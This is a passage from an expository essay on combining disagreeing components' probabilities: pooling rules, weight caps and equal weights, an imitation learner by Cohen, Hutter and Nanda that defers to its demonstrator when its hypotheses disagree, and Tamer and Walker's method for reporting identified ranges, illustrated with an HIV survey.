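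Designers can avoid dictatorship by giving up one of the requirements. The logarithmic pool handles shared evidence consistently but doesn't combine probabilities event by event. A linear pool that caps each component's weight below 1 does combine them event by event, so it can't always preserve independence or handle shared evidence consistently.

### When the outvoted component is right

The main objection to limiting a component's influence is that the limits also apply when the component is right. If one component gives 0.9 to a true statement and nine others give 0.1, the median is 0.1. Chen's tests of votes among unequal models showed that this is a serious drawback on questions whose answers become known. A designer who has a good record of past answers usually shouldn't ignore it.

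Capping a component's influence on unsettled questions wastes information if the component's skill carries over to them. If its skill doesn't carry over, the cap is as likely to suppress an error as a correct belief, and no outcome will show which is the case.

Nothing in the data justifies equal weights either. In the example with one component at 0.9 and nine at 0.1, equal weights give 0.18. If the designer adds seven copies of the first component, the result rises to 0.48, even though no component has changed its answer and no new evidence has arrived. Whoever decides what counts as a separate component therefore has much of the influence that equal weights were supposed to remove.

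A rule can treat components alike without giving them equal weights. Koliander and colleagues point out that the weights may depend on the answers, as long as the same formula applies to every component. A trimmed mean does this by giving extreme answers no weight. But distrusting extreme answers is also a choice that doesn't come from the data.

In their review of pooling rules, Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling may be justifiable on procedural grounds but not as a way to reach the best-supported belief. The same seems true of caps and equal weights on unsettled questions. They can be a fair way to share influence, but they don't make the answer more likely to be true.

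### Declining to answer

When its components disagree, an ensemble can request help instead of choosing between them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a system of this kind that learns to imitate a person, called the demonstrator. The system's components are hypotheses about what the demonstrator would do, and Bayes' rule updates their weights.

At each step, the system ranks the hypotheses by weight. It considers a hypothesis only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The system then assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

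In the earlier mixture, A has weight 0.9 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, while B has weight 0.1 and gives it 0.05. If the threshold α is 0.05, the system considers both components. The lowest probability either one gives is 0.05 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no". These sum to 0.1, so the system asks for help the other 90% of the time. If α is 0.2, the system ignores B and follows A without ever asking. A low threshold therefore prevents A from dictating the answer, but it also lets B block the answer with only a tenth of the weight.

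Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of always staying among those taken seriously, where w is its starting weight. If w is 0.1, an α of 0.001 makes this probability at least 99%. They also prove that requests for help become rare over time. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator choosing the actions, it stays unlikely with the imitator choosing them, provided that the correct hypothesis stays among those taken seriously and that the consequences of an action don't depend on who chose it.

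The guaranteed limit on requests is very loose. With two possible actions and the values above, it allows several hundred billion requests at a 90% chance of asking. The system made far fewer requests in a small simulation, where it learned a travel agent's restaurant recommendations for three clients from about half a million hypotheses. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

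The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right, which is rarely true of a model of a person. They also assume that the designer can choose a suitable α without knowing w. In addition, the method needs someone who can answer its questions. The travel agent can always say what they would recommend, but nobody can supply the truth about the continuum hypothesis. A system that asked a mathematician would only be letting that person decide what it believes.

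### Reporting the range

If the data limit the answer to a range, an ensemble can report that range instead of one number. In the HIV survey, this would mean reporting about 6.6% to 11.2% instead of 7%. No component's prior can then shift the reported answer toward a particular value inside the range.

The survey's percentages are uncertain, so the ends of the range are too. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, deal with this by using a prior only for quantities that the data can identify. Applied to the survey, their approach would generate many plausible combinations of positive, negative and missing results, and calculate a range from each. If one combination has 6.2% positive and 5.0% missing, its range is 6.2% to 11.2%. Another with 7.1% positive and 4.4% missing gives 7.1% to 11.5%.

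Tamer and Walker prove that, under suitable conditions, these ranges approach the true range as the amount of data grows, so the prior eventually stops mattering. Their method is meant for economic models of choices, such as whether a firm enters a market. It can use continuous variables like income directly, whereas earlier methods often had to sort them into a few groups, which could make the range unnecessarily wide.

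However, a range may be too wide to guide a decision. On a completely unsettled yes-or-no question, the range runs from 0 to 1. Someone who has to act then needs either a rule for choosing a value within the range or a decision that works reasonably well across all of it.

The range also depends on the model's assumptions. Tamer and Walker's method can detect some bad assumptions because no value fits the data under them. But it can't detect a false assumption that is compatible with everything the survey recorded. For instance, assuming that the HIV results are missing at random would shrink the range to a single value.
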